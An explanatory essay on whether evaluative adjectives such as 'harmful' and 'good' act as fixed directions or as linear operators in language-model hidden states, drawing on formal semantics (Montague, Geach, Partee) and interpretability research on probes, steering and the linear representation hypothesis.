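# Qualifiers as linear maps: can "harmful", "deceptive", "good" and "fair" be found as operators inside language models?

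## Nouns as vectors, qualifiers as functions, and where both appear in a language model

A qualifier is a word that modifies a noun, as "red" does in "red car". Evaluative qualifiers, such as "harmful", "deceptive", "good" and "fair", also pass judgement. Inside a language model, both nouns and qualifiers are represented as long lists of numbers. To tell whether a model is dealing with something harmful, researchers usually search those numbers for a single direction, a fixed pattern that stands for "harmful" wherever the idea comes up. They are assuming that the word contributes much the same thing each time. But a harmful chemical might burn skin or poison a river, while a harmful rumour might get someone fired. If "harmful" does different things to "chemical" and to "rumour", a search for one "harmful" direction may not find it.

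Linguists have an alternative view, older than language models, in which an adjective is an operation that turns one noun meaning into another. Computational linguists later implemented this view by representing each noun as a list of numbers and each adjective as a grid of numbers.

### Words as lists of numbers

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers can locate a point on a map and three can locate a point in a room, and the same arithmetic works with three hundred. Distributional semantics gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *A Context-theoretic Framework for Compositionality in Distributional Semantics* (Clarke, 2011) quotes the linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which both fit the blank in "I just took my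 __ to the vet". Early programs counted which words appeared near which others, and learning algorithms took over in the 2010s. Both methods give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "cord" is close to "string" and far from "smile".

One weakness of giving each word a single vector is that the vector for "mouse" has to cover both the animal and the device. Phrases also need vectors. One could count the contexts of "harmful chemical" as if it were one word, but most phrases are too rare for that, so their vectors have to be computed from those of their words. The simplest method is to add the two words' vectors, but then "harmful" contributes the same numbers to every noun.

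### Adjectives as functions

Logicians had met the same difficulty in another notation. Richard Montague (1930–1971), a specialist in set theory and modal logic, thought that one mathematical theory could cover both English and the artificial languages of logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) explains, his work follows the principle of compositionality, by which the meanings of the parts and the way grammar combines them determine the meaning of the whole.

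The meaning of an adjective-noun phrase is only sometimes the overlap of the two words' meanings. Overlap works for "red car", which picks out whatever is both red and a car. *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) describes the standard problems with applying it more widely. A fake gun is not a gun, so it can't be in the overlap of fake things and guns. Even the meaning of "red" depends on the noun, since a red Ferrari is red on the outside and a red watermelon is red on the inside.

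Montague's remedy was to treat the adjective as a function, a rule that takes one input and returns one output. As Hans Kamp's *Two theories about adjectives* (1975) summarizes it, the meaning of "clever" turns the meaning of "man" into that of "clever man", and the meaning of "poodle" into that of "clever poodle". Such a function can treat each noun differently. Its output also doesn't have to be a subset of its input, so the theory can handle "fake gun" and doesn't make "Every alleged thief is a thief" a logical truth. Elbourne's *Adjectives without syntactic categories* (2026) reports that three other philosophers, Clark, Lewis and Parsons, seem to have reached the idea independently at about the same time.

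The function view allows an adjective's meaning to depend on its noun, but doesn't require it. In Elbourne's own definition, a cute donkey is something that is a donkey and is cute, which is the overlap rule again. Context beyond the noun can also shift an adjective's meaning. Elbourne discusses an example from the linguist Beesley in which somebody asks which of the men over there is Quang and is told he is "the short Vietnamese". The natural reading is that Quang is short for a man, so the standard of shortness comes from the conversation and not from the word "Vietnamese". Kamp, an early supporter of the function view, switched to the rival view, in which adjectives and nouns have the same kind of meaning and a separate rule intersects them. Elbourne concedes that the rival view is now more popular, but argues that the function view can accommodate context just as well. So a difference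 between harmful chemicals and harmful rumours is consistent with the function view but doesn't prove it.

Montague's theory also doesn't specify the functions themselves. Baroni and Zamparelli complained that formal semantics "has nothing to say on how these functions should be constructed". They proposed representing each adjective as a matrix and learning its numbers from text.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a vector by it gives a new vector. This multiplication is what "linear map" means. Suppose, for the sake of a small invented example, that word vectors had only four places, and that the places had readable labels (in practice they don't): substance, statement, injury and disgrace. "Chemical" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "rumour" is (0, 1, 0, 0). A matrix for "harmful" could look like this:

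| Output | from substance | from statement | from injury | from disgrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| statement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| injury | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| disgrace | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each place in the result comes from multiplying one row of the matrix by the noun's vector, place by place, and adding up the products. For "chemical", the injury row gives 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 1, and the four rows together give (1, 0, 1, 0). "Rumour" becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). Subtracting the plain noun from the phrase leaves the displacement, the change that the qualifier made. The displacement is (0, 0, 1, 0) for "chemical" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "rumour", so a single matrix produced two displacements with no nonzero place in common. Baroni and Zamparelli hoped the matrix for "green" would work the same way, perhaps moving "chair" towards colour and "initiative" towards politics.

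They called the hope somewhat optimistic, since it requires the vector for "chair" to have values near zero in the dimensions that matter for "initiative". Many nouns don't meet this kind of condition. A letter, for example, is both an object and a statement. If its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0), the matrix above turns it into (1, 1, 1, 1), harmful to both the body and the reputation, even if the letter contained only poison or only libel. This happens because a linear map always transforms the parts of a mixture separately and adds the results, so it can't select one part over another. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) lists whether linear maps are suitable for composition in natural language among the field's open questions.

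### What a transformer does with "harmful chemical"

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer "the standard architecture for building large language models". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how it works by following one piece of text through it. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token gets a starting vector from a table, and at this point "chemical" has the same vector in every sentence, much as in the older distributional models. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds for it at one layer.

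Each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component produce these additions.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the current token's stream. Beckmann and Queloz use the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head that specialised in adjectives would add information from "scared" and "winged" to "creature", making "fly" or "huddle" more likely as the next word and "debate" less likely.

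The other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function that suppresses weak values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Because of the non-linear step, the effect of two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Beckmann and Queloz use the example of "Golden Gate" and "Bridge". Once attention has put both into one token's hidden state, an MLP can combine them into a feature specific to that bridge. "Harmful" and "chemical" could interact in the same way.

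A transformer has no separate matrix for "harmful". All words share its matrices, and only the starting vector is specific to "harmful". Researchers who speak of a "harmful" operator in a model mean a regularity in how hidden states change. They take the hidden states of many nouns without the qualifier and the hidden states of the same nouns with it, and test whether one matrix turns the first set into the second with a small error. If such a matrix exists, it summarizes what the whole network did and can't be found by searching the model's stored weights.

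Word order limits how the noun can affect the result. In most current models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states of "harmful" are identical in "harmful chemical" and "harmful rumour" if the preceding text is the same. Any one attention head therefore has the same vector to pass from "harmful" to either noun, and the noun affects only how much of it arrives. Several heads can pass on different vectors in different proportions, so attention alone can change the direction of the combined result somewhat. The MLPs that follow probably give the noun and qualifier more room to interact.

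### Where the qualifier ends up

The left-to-right rule also determines where to look for a qualifier's effect. The hidden state of "drug" can carry "harmful" in "harmful drug", where the qualifier comes first, but not in "the drug is harmful". Up to and including "drug", that sentence is the same as "the drug is cheap", so the hidden states are the same too. A researcher who measured at the noun would find no trace of harm, but this would not show that the model had failed to represent it. The model can combine the two meanings only at "harmful" or a later token. French puts most adjectives after the noun, so the same problem would arise even within a simple noun phrase.

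Linguists have also had difficulty relating the two positions. The theory that Kamp's chapter describes treats "This dog is clever" as short for "This dog is a clever dog", or perhaps "a clever animal", so it needs only one function. Baroni and Zamparelli would have trained a separate matrix for each position, and they acknowledged that their model failed to capture what the two constructions share. In a transformer, there is likewise no guarantee that a map fitted on "harmful drug" will also describe "the drug is harmful".

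There is some direct evidence that models carry information from modifiers to nouns. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied two small models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used ambiguous nouns that the preceding word makes clear, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They had to leave out the dataset's verbs because the clue comes after the verb, as in "broke the promise". In the smaller model, one attention head in the third layer placed an average of 0.76 of its attention on the modifier when the model reached the noun.

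To a degree, this head was just attending to the previous word. When Rivière and Trott wrote "friendly sort of lamb" instead, it mostly attended to "of". A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly", as did a number of heads in the larger model. Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads and checked how well the models' hidden states for the nouns still matched human judgements of how related two uses of a word are. In the small model, disabling either or both of the two heads lowered the score more than disabling other heads in that layer did, by about a fifth of the intact score. In the larger model the extra loss was tiny, and there was none in the layer that best matched human judgements. Rivière and Trott suspect that other heads do overlapping work there. They also leave open whether the heads treat an unambiguous noun, as in "marinated pork", the same way. This matters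 here because "chemical" and "rumour" are not ambiguous in the way "lamb" is.

A later experiment gives another reason to be cautious about inferring a mechanism from an attention pattern. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) examined four heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The woman by the window is", the experiment forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "window". On a scale where 1 means the model continues as if "woman" were the only noun and 0 as if "window" were, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The model mostly kept to the right subject, presumably because the information reached the verb by other routes. These heads link verbs to subjects rather than nouns to modifiers, and GPT-2 small is weak by present standards. Still, a head that attends from "chemical"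 to "harmful" shows one path the information could take, and the model may not depend on it.

People use directions to monitor models and to steer them. To monitor a model, they use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states. The probe scores each state against a direction and flags the high scores. To steer a model, engineers change its hidden states along a direction while it runs. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge direction was set to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge.

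In the four-place example, the direction (0, 0, 1, 1) would make a good monitor. Multiplying it place by place with a vector and adding the results gives 1 for "harmful chemical", 1 for "harmful rumour" and 0 for either noun alone. So a search for one "harmful" direction can succeed even though the word changes the two nouns differently. But adding that direction to "chemical", as a crude attempt at steering would, gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which represents a chemical that both burns the skin and ruins reputations.

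## How a fixed direction and an operator make different predictions

Testing whether "harmful" works as a fixed direction or as an operator requires phrases for which the two views predict different hidden states. Writing both views as formulas shows which phrases to try.

### Four formulas

Let h be the hidden state of a noun without a qualifier. Each account is a rule for getting from h to the hidden state of the same noun with the qualifier.

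On the additive account the result is h + v. The vector v belongs to the qualifier and is the same for every noun.

On the rank-one account, the result is h + u(w·h), where w·h is a single number, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in w and h. The displacement always lies along u, and w·h sets its length. "Harmful" could therefore move "acid" further than "soap", but only along the same line.

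On the affine account, the result is Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a constant vector. A nonlinear account allows any function of h. Mitchell and Lapata's (2010) general framework for composition goes further, letting the phrase's vector depend on both words, the grammatical relation between them and what people know about the world. They give the example that a good lawyer may nit-pick over details, which doesn't make someone a good neighbour. A formula for a single qualifier has to encode all such knowledge in W and b, or in the nonlinear function.

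The additive and rank-one accounts are special cases of the affine one. In the additive account, W is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b is v. In the rank-one account, W is I + uwᵀ, where uwᵀ is the matrix that maps h to u(w·h), and b is zero. In every case the displacement is (W − I)h + b, so the accounts differ mainly in the rank of W − I.

| Account | W − I | b | What can differ between nouns |
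|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | all zeros | v | nothing |
| Rank-one | rank 1 | zero | the amount of change |
| Low-rank affine | a small rank | any vector | the amount and, within limits, the kind |
| Full affine | any rank | any vector | the amount and the kind |

The rank of W itself would be misleading here. On the additive account W is the identity matrix, which has the highest rank possible.

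### Two kinds of harm

We can reuse the four-place example, with the places relabelled as physical, social, damage to health and damage to standing. "Chemical" is now (2, 0, 0, 0) and "rumour" is (0, 2, 0, 0). As before, "harmful" copies the first place into the third and the second into the fourth, so "harmful chemical" is (2, 0, 2, 0) and "harmful rumour" is (0, 2, 0, 2).

The displacements are (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The best single vector to add to both nouns is their average, (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding it gives a prediction of (2, 0, 1, 1) for "harmful chemical". The error is (0, 0, 1, −1), which has length √2, or about 1.4, compared with 2 for the displacement itself. The error for "harmful rumour" is the same size. The copying operator, whose W − I has rank two, predicts both phrases exactly.

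A rank-one map without a constant does no better than addition, because it can vary the amount of change but not the kind. It can get "harmful chemical" right by copying only the physical value, but then it doesn't move "rumour" at all, and the total squared error is 4, the same as for addition.

Adding a constant lets the rank-one map fit both nouns. With b = (0, 0, 1, 1), u = (0, 0, 1, −1) and w = (½, −½, 0, 0), "chemical" moves by b + u and "rumour" by b − u, and both shifts are exactly right. The fit is exact because there are only two nouns, and a line runs through any two points. It fails for a third noun at (2, 2, 0, 0), which is as physical as the chemical and as social as the rumour. The copying operator moves this noun by (0, 0, 2, 2), but the rank-one map with a constant moves it by only (0, 0, 1, 1). Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. A hidden state has thousands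 of coordinates, so an affine map can usually fit a few hundred nouns perfectly whatever the qualifier does, even if its effect is nonlinear. Finding out how much rank is needed therefore requires testing on held-out nouns.

The choice of nouns also matters. For a noun at (1, 1, 0, 0), the average of "chemical" and "rumour", addition and the copying operator both predict (1, 1, 1, 1). In general, if the true rule is affine and h̄ is the average noun, addition is wrong by (W − I)(h − h̄). This error is zero for the average noun and for any noun that differs from it only in ways that don't affect the change the qualifier makes. For example, a noun at (1, 1, 3, 0) is far from the average, but addition is exactly right for it because the change "harmful" makes in this example doesn't depend on existing damage. A useful test needs nouns that differ in ways that do affect the change.

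Researchers often check for a common direction by measuring the angle between each displacement and the average displacement. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, a cosine of 0.71, so the average direction accounts for only half of each displacement's squared length. A cosine of 0.71 would still look like strong support for a single direction, because two random vectors with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero.

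Real displacements can look much like this. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) recorded the hidden states of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, such as one about the feelings that the word evokes. Its figures work out to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees between a word's displacement and the average direction. The largest single component explained 7 to 15% of the variance, but this is weak evidence against a common shift, because this kind of analysis normally subtracts the average first. Together the figures suggest a substantial shared shift plus a large part that depends on the word.

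The word-dependent part was partly systematic. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones, and Hu and colleagues could partly predict the displacements of held-out words in one model from similarities between displacements in another. But none of their prompts put an adjective before the word, so the result shows what a noun-dependent displacement looks like, but not that "harmful" produces one.

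Some evidence also supports addition. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that in some embedding models the sum of the embeddings for "red" and "ball" came almost as close to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" did. But a sum can be close to the phrase's embedding and still get the displacement from the noun to the phrase wrong.

Research has found a related limit on rank in task vectors, which are hidden states that researchers insert into a prompt to make a model perform a task without examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues, from a simplified one-layer transformer, that a single inserted vector can achieve only what a rank-one matrix can. In its experiments, such vectors failed on general one-to-one mappings. When the task was to capitalize letters, they could produce the right letter but not distinguish upper from lower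 case. This result is only analogous to the limit discussed here, because the matrix in that argument isn't W − I.

### Swapping two qualifiers

A fake harmful drug is made to seem harmful, while a harmful fake drug is a counterfeit that does damage. The qualifier nearer the noun applies first. If both qualifiers add fixed vectors to a representation h, their order can't matter, since h + v₁ + v₂ equals h + v₂ + v₁.

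Operators can give different results when applied in a different order. Suppose that "fake" sets damage to health, the third coordinate, to zero, and that "drug" is (2, 0, 0, 0). "Harmful drug" is (2, 0, 2, 0), and applying "fake" to it gives (2, 0, 0, 0). In the other order, "fake" leaves "drug" unchanged because its damage to health is already zero, and applying "harmful" then gives (2, 0, 2, 0).

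Many pairs of operators commute, though. If M₁ and M₂ are the two W − I matrices and we leave out constants, the two orders differ by (M₂M₁ − M₁M₂)h, which is zero whenever neither qualifier responds to what the other one changes. If "slanderous" only copied the social value into damage to standing, it would commute with "harmful". So the test can give evidence against addition, when the two orders differ, but not for it. The test also can't measure rank, because two rank-one operators, like "fake" in the example, may fail to commute.

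A difference between "fake harmful drug" and "harmful fake drug" could be due to position alone. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways networks might combine vectors without losing their order. With plain addition, a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would have the same representation. One remedy is matrix binding, which multiplies each vector by a matrix for its position before adding. For a noun with two qualifiers, the result would be h + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂, where y₁ is the qualifier next to the noun and y₂ is the one before it. Swapping the qualifiers changes the result even though neither acts on the noun. Attention layers do something similar to matrix binding.

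Comparing four phrases controls for this: "fake cheap drug", "fake harmful drug", "old cheap drug" and "old harmful drug". If each position just has its own matrix, replacing "cheap" with "harmful" makes the same difference after "fake" as after "old", which is A₁ applied to the difference between "harmful" and "cheap". If "fake" is an operator like the one above, it removes the damage that "harmful" adds, and "old" presumably doesn't. Even then, it would be unclear what "fake" had acted on, because it comes before "harmful" and the model may have used it to change the hidden state of "harmful" before anything reached "drug".

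### The case for directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses, but it has counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that this makes it nearly impossible to refute, and want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Their supporting cases include deception and harmful behaviour, for which researchers found directions in the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet.

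*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines the hypothesis exactly, using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A concept has a direction if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of the same vector. The multiple can vary between pairs, so the definition is a little looser than h + v. Like the rank-one account, it lets the noun affect the size of the change but not its direction.

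They proved from this definition that the direction works as a probe for the concept. Adding a matching direction steers the model, changing the target concept and leaving independent concepts alone. The two directions coincide if angles are measured in a way that puts independent concepts at right angles to each other.

They then tested 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each word pair in a concept, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair aligned with it more than random word pairs did. The left-out pairs did so for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

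Beating random pairs is a weak test here, since displacements at 45 degrees to the average would pass it easily. The pairs linking things to their colours passed as sharing a direction, and so did those linking countries to their capitals. But a single vector can lead from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo only if the two countries differ in exactly the way their capitals do. The shared direction probably captures the step from countries to cities, and something that depends on the country picks out the right city. A "harmful" direction could likewise capture damage in general but not the kind of damage.

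None of the 27 concepts is a comparison between a noun with an evaluative qualifier and the same noun without one. The tests for a common direction also used the vectors that score possible next words, not the hidden states of nouns in the model's middle layers. Park and colleagues left those layers to future work. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory applies only to the last layer, while probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers.

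Some versions of the hypothesis are compatible with operators. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argues that features in a linear representation can have more than one dimension, as long as features combine by addition and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets more intense. "Harmful" could then be a two-dimensional feature, with damage to health along one axis and damage to reputation along the other. A rank-two operator would produce such a feature, with the noun determining the position in the plane.

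*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims. A displacement and a probe are both lists of numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If an invertible matrix A converts each hidden state h into Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep giving the same scores. Angles between displacements generally change, but exact rank doesn't, which is a reason to measure rank as well as average cosines. In practice, noise gives almost any fitted matrix full rank, so researchers count only the components above some threshold, and that count depends on the coordinates.

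### What a linear read-out leaves open

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that directions are a consequence of how transformers are built. Attention heads copy information by multiplying a hidden state h by a matrix, and the model's last step scores possible next words in the same way. If one of these linear steps can recover a feature, such as whether a thing is harmful, in every context, then there is a vector w for which w·h depends only on the feature's value. When two contexts have the same value, the difference between their hidden states has a dot product of zero with w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the relevant information lies in a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that is the same in all contexts. They also argue that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs only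 a single direction.

The four-place example satisfies the theorem, even though the theorem seems to rule out an operator for "harmful". The direction (0, 0, 1, 1), which already worked as a monitor, can serve as w. The two harmful states differ by (2, −2, 2, −2), which is orthogonal to w, as the theorem requires, and the displacements still point in different directions.

The argument excludes something narrower. If the product of a hidden state with w gives "harmful" as a yes-or-no value, every displacement from a harmless state to a harmful one must have the same product with w. In a hidden state with 4,000 dimensions, this fixes one dimension of the displacement and leaves 3,999 free. According to the proof, contexts with the same value "can differ arbitrarily in directions orthogonal to" w. The proof then splits each hidden state into a relevant and an irrelevant part, with the claim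 that the split is unique. That holds only if the relevant part has to be parallel to w, because otherwise one could move any vector orthogonal to w from one part to the other.

The argument also assumes that a linear step can recover the feature, and some parts of a transformer aren't linear. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear last step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs the numbers formed a circular pattern, and in those the probe succeeded. Linear read-outs therefore appear to encourage simple geometry, but features that only the nonlinear MLPs use would be under less pressure to have it. Saurez and colleagues also exempt features that work by matching queries and keys, and say that they don't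 establish when a subspace shrinks to a single direction.

They also predict that a word's own hidden state supplies the direction for its concept. In LLaMA3-8B, directions taken from class names sorted animal descriptions into six classes with 84% accuracy, using the best attention head. Accuracy was 52% for sentences expressing six emotions, the task closest to evaluation. That is well above the 17% expected from guessing, but using a single direction per emotion still misclassified nearly half the sentences.

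Directions may not be stable across contexts either. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's representations of questions on a topic can flip as the conversation goes on, even when the researchers just replay a fictional conversation. So a direction that works in some contexts may not meet the theorem's condition, which covers every context.

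An operator might correctly describe the hidden states for "harmful chemical" and "harmful rumour" but explain nothing about the model's behaviour if the two states differed only in dimensions that don't affect the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of the dimensions in a hidden state have no effect on the output. But a model that goes on to write about burns in one case and lost jobs in the other must be using some of the difference. Part of that difference could come from the nouns, so the displacements need to be measured separately.

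### What operators would do to a list of features

Matrix binding has a matrix for each position, whereas the operator account has one for each qualifier. Under matrix binding, a qualifier x and a noun h combine as Ax + Bh. The matrix B is the same for "harmful", "red" and "old", and only the constant Ax changes. The displacement from the bare noun is Ax + (B − I)h, where B − I can have a high rank. A researcher could therefore fit a matrix to "harmful" phrases and find that it needs many dimensions, when it only describes what happens to any noun after any adjective. Comparing "harmful chemical" with "old chemical" avoids this problem. Under matrix binding, the difference between the two phrases stays the same when the noun changes, but under the operator account it can vary.

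Tensor binding, another mechanism in Wattenberg and Viégas's survey, is much closer to an operator. It multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and usually compresses the resulting grid back into a vector of the original size. If the qualifier is held fixed, this becomes a linear map from nouns to phrases, and each qualifier has a different map. It isn't clear that real networks do this. One study found little sign of it in CLIP, an image-and-text model, while another found related structures in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

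Either mechanism would cause problems for methods that describe a model by listing its features as directions. The main such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a long list of directions. Under matrix binding, one concept can appear in the list several times, once for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's hidden state through a matrix A. If v stands for toxic content, a toxic word has v in its hidden state, and the word after it has Av. A probe trained only on the second word would learn Av, but the network's output might depend mostly on v. The best vector for detecting toxicity could then be the wrong one for reducing it. Several studies have reported this kind of mismatch, with other causes or no known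 cause.

With tensor binding, each pair of features gets its own direction, so 1,000 features could produce a million combinations, most of them too rare for an autoencoder to find. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, an autoencoder's list of features may include "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture". They suspect that something like this explains why one autoencoder had separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. Similarly, the list might contain toxic chemicals and damaging rumours with nothing to indicate that "harmful" is part of both.

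Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural, and most of them concern idealised networks with random matrices. They suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many apparently redundant features, which would be strong evidence that the features are echoes of one another. Researchers could search in the same way for a matrix that maps the features for many plain nouns to the features for their harmful versions.

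## Choosing evaluative words and the nouns to test them on

Before looking for a matrix that turns plain nouns into harmful ones, a researcher has to choose the nouns and some other qualifiers to compare with "harmful". A poor choice can lead the researcher to mistake simple addition for an operator, or to miss a real operator and see only an average direction. Linguists have long sorted adjectives by how much their meaning depends on the noun, and these classes are a good source of comparison words.

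### What each class of adjective implies

| Class | Inference | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective ("electronic") | This electronic lock is a gift, so it is an electronic gift. | Yes |
| Subsective ("skilful") | She is a skilful surgeon, so she is a surgeon. | Yes |
| | She is a skilful surgeon and a violinist, so she is a skilful violinist. | No |
| Relative ("large") | This is a large flea, so it is a flea. | Yes |
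| | This is a large flea, so it is a large animal. | No |
| Plain non-subsective ("alleged") | He is an alleged thief, so he is a thief. | No |
| | He is an alleged thief, so he is not a thief. | No |
| Privative non-subsective ("fake") | This is a fake gun, so it is not a gun. | Disputed |

The flea example comes from Kamp's *Two theories about adjectives*. Partee's *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (2007) sets out the surgeon test and lists "good" as subsective, meaning that a good surgeon is a surgeon but may play the violin badly.

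"Large" and "skilful" fail their tests for different reasons. A large flea is large for a flea, so the noun changes the threshold, but the scale is still size. The conversation may set the threshold instead, as it did for "the short Vietnamese", so Partee suggests that a word like "tall" may be an intersective adjective with a movable threshold. With "skilful", the noun changes which ability is in question. The two kinds of adjective also take different prepositions in English, as in "tall *for* a five-year-old" and "skilful *as* a surgeon". "Good" takes both. If hidden states followed the same pattern, a rank-one map might be enough for "large", because only the amount varies, but not for "skilful".

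Partee doubts that any adjective is truly privative. "Is that gun real or fake?" is a sensible question only if "gun" can cover both kinds, so Partee suggests that "fake" first broadens the noun's meaning and then picks out some of the things it now covers. Some of the evidence comes from Polish, where speakers can put the words for "good", "skilful" and "counterfeit" at the opposite end of a sentence from the nouns they modify, but not the word for "alleged".

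Whether a fake thing still counts as the real thing also depends on the noun. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) uses human judgements of 798 phrases built from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns. People never accepted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically a watch. A fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd, but one made of painted dummies is less likely to. A word list should therefore record the class of each phrase, not just of each adjective.

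### Geach's argument that "good" needs a noun

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach divided adjectives into two kinds. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red", so he called "red" predicative. "This is a big flea" doesn't split this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. He called adjectives like "big" attributive, and argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

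In the argument for "good", one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyesight can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. But no two people could learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car", because nobody can judge the object good without knowing what it is.

Rind and Tillinghast, in *What Is an Attributive Adjective?*, point out that the flea example shows an inference failing, while the car example shows that "that distant object is good" makes no complete claim until someone supplies a noun. They argue that needing a noun is what makes an adjective attributive, and that failed inferences are only a symptom, which could have another cause. They imagine a noun, "nort", that negates whatever adjective comes before it, so that a red nort isn't red. "Red" would then fail the splitting test because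 of a peculiarity of the noun. A displacement that varies between nouns could also reflect peculiarities of the nouns, which is one reason to pair every noun with several qualifiers.

Geach's opponents, whom he called the Oxford Moralists, argued that because knives and stomachs are good for different qualities, the constant part of "good" must be commendation. This is close to the additive account, since "good" would add the same approval to every noun. Geach replied that "good burglar" describes how well someone burgles and doesn't commend him. (The phrase also doesn't split into "good" and "a burglar", though Geach used the example only against the commendation view.) A list for testing "good" should therefore include nouns like "burglar" and "cut-throat". If it has only nouns like "nurse" and "bridge", approval and quality will always occur together, and a direction for approval will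 look like the meaning of "good".

Geach compared "good" to "the square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, because 2 has to be doubled and 3 tripled. "The square of" still has one meaning and gives a definite result for each number. Similarly, "good" could be a single function that gives different results for knives and stomachs. But squaring is not linear, since the square of 2 + 3 is 25, while the squares of 2 and 3 add up to 13. So even if Geach was right about "good", his argument supports treating it as a function of the noun, but not necessarily as a matrix.

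### The reply: an ordinary predicate with a gap

Szabó's *Adjectives in context* (2001) takes the difficulties with "good" as a reason to treat most adjectives as incomplete predicates. On this view, "good" applies to a thing directly, as "red" does, but the context must supply what the thing is good at or good for. The noun is often just the easiest source of that information. Silk's *Evaluational Adjectives* develops a related idea, that an evaluative adjective assigns things degrees on a scale that depends on context.

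Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, give an example where the noun doesn't determine what the adjective evaluates. Two friends are discussing a televised dance contest for people from all walks of life, and one says that last night there was "an excellent pianist and a rather mediocre actor". The natural reading is that the pianist danced well and the actor danced not very well.

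Both accounts predict that "good" will usually have different effects on "pianist" and "actor". On Geach's account, this is because "good" is by nature a function that needs a noun as its input. On the other account, "good" is a property that is incomplete without a standard, and the noun matters only because it suggests one. If so, supplying the standard some other way should remove most of the noun's influence. A researcher could test this by putting a sentence about the dancing contest before "good pianist" and "good actor" and checking whether the two displacements become more alike. If they did, that would suggest that the nouns had been supplying the standard. The function view could still be right, because a function could take the context as a second input. But the result would show that a matrix fitted without such a sentence partly reflects the standards the model inferred from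 the nouns.

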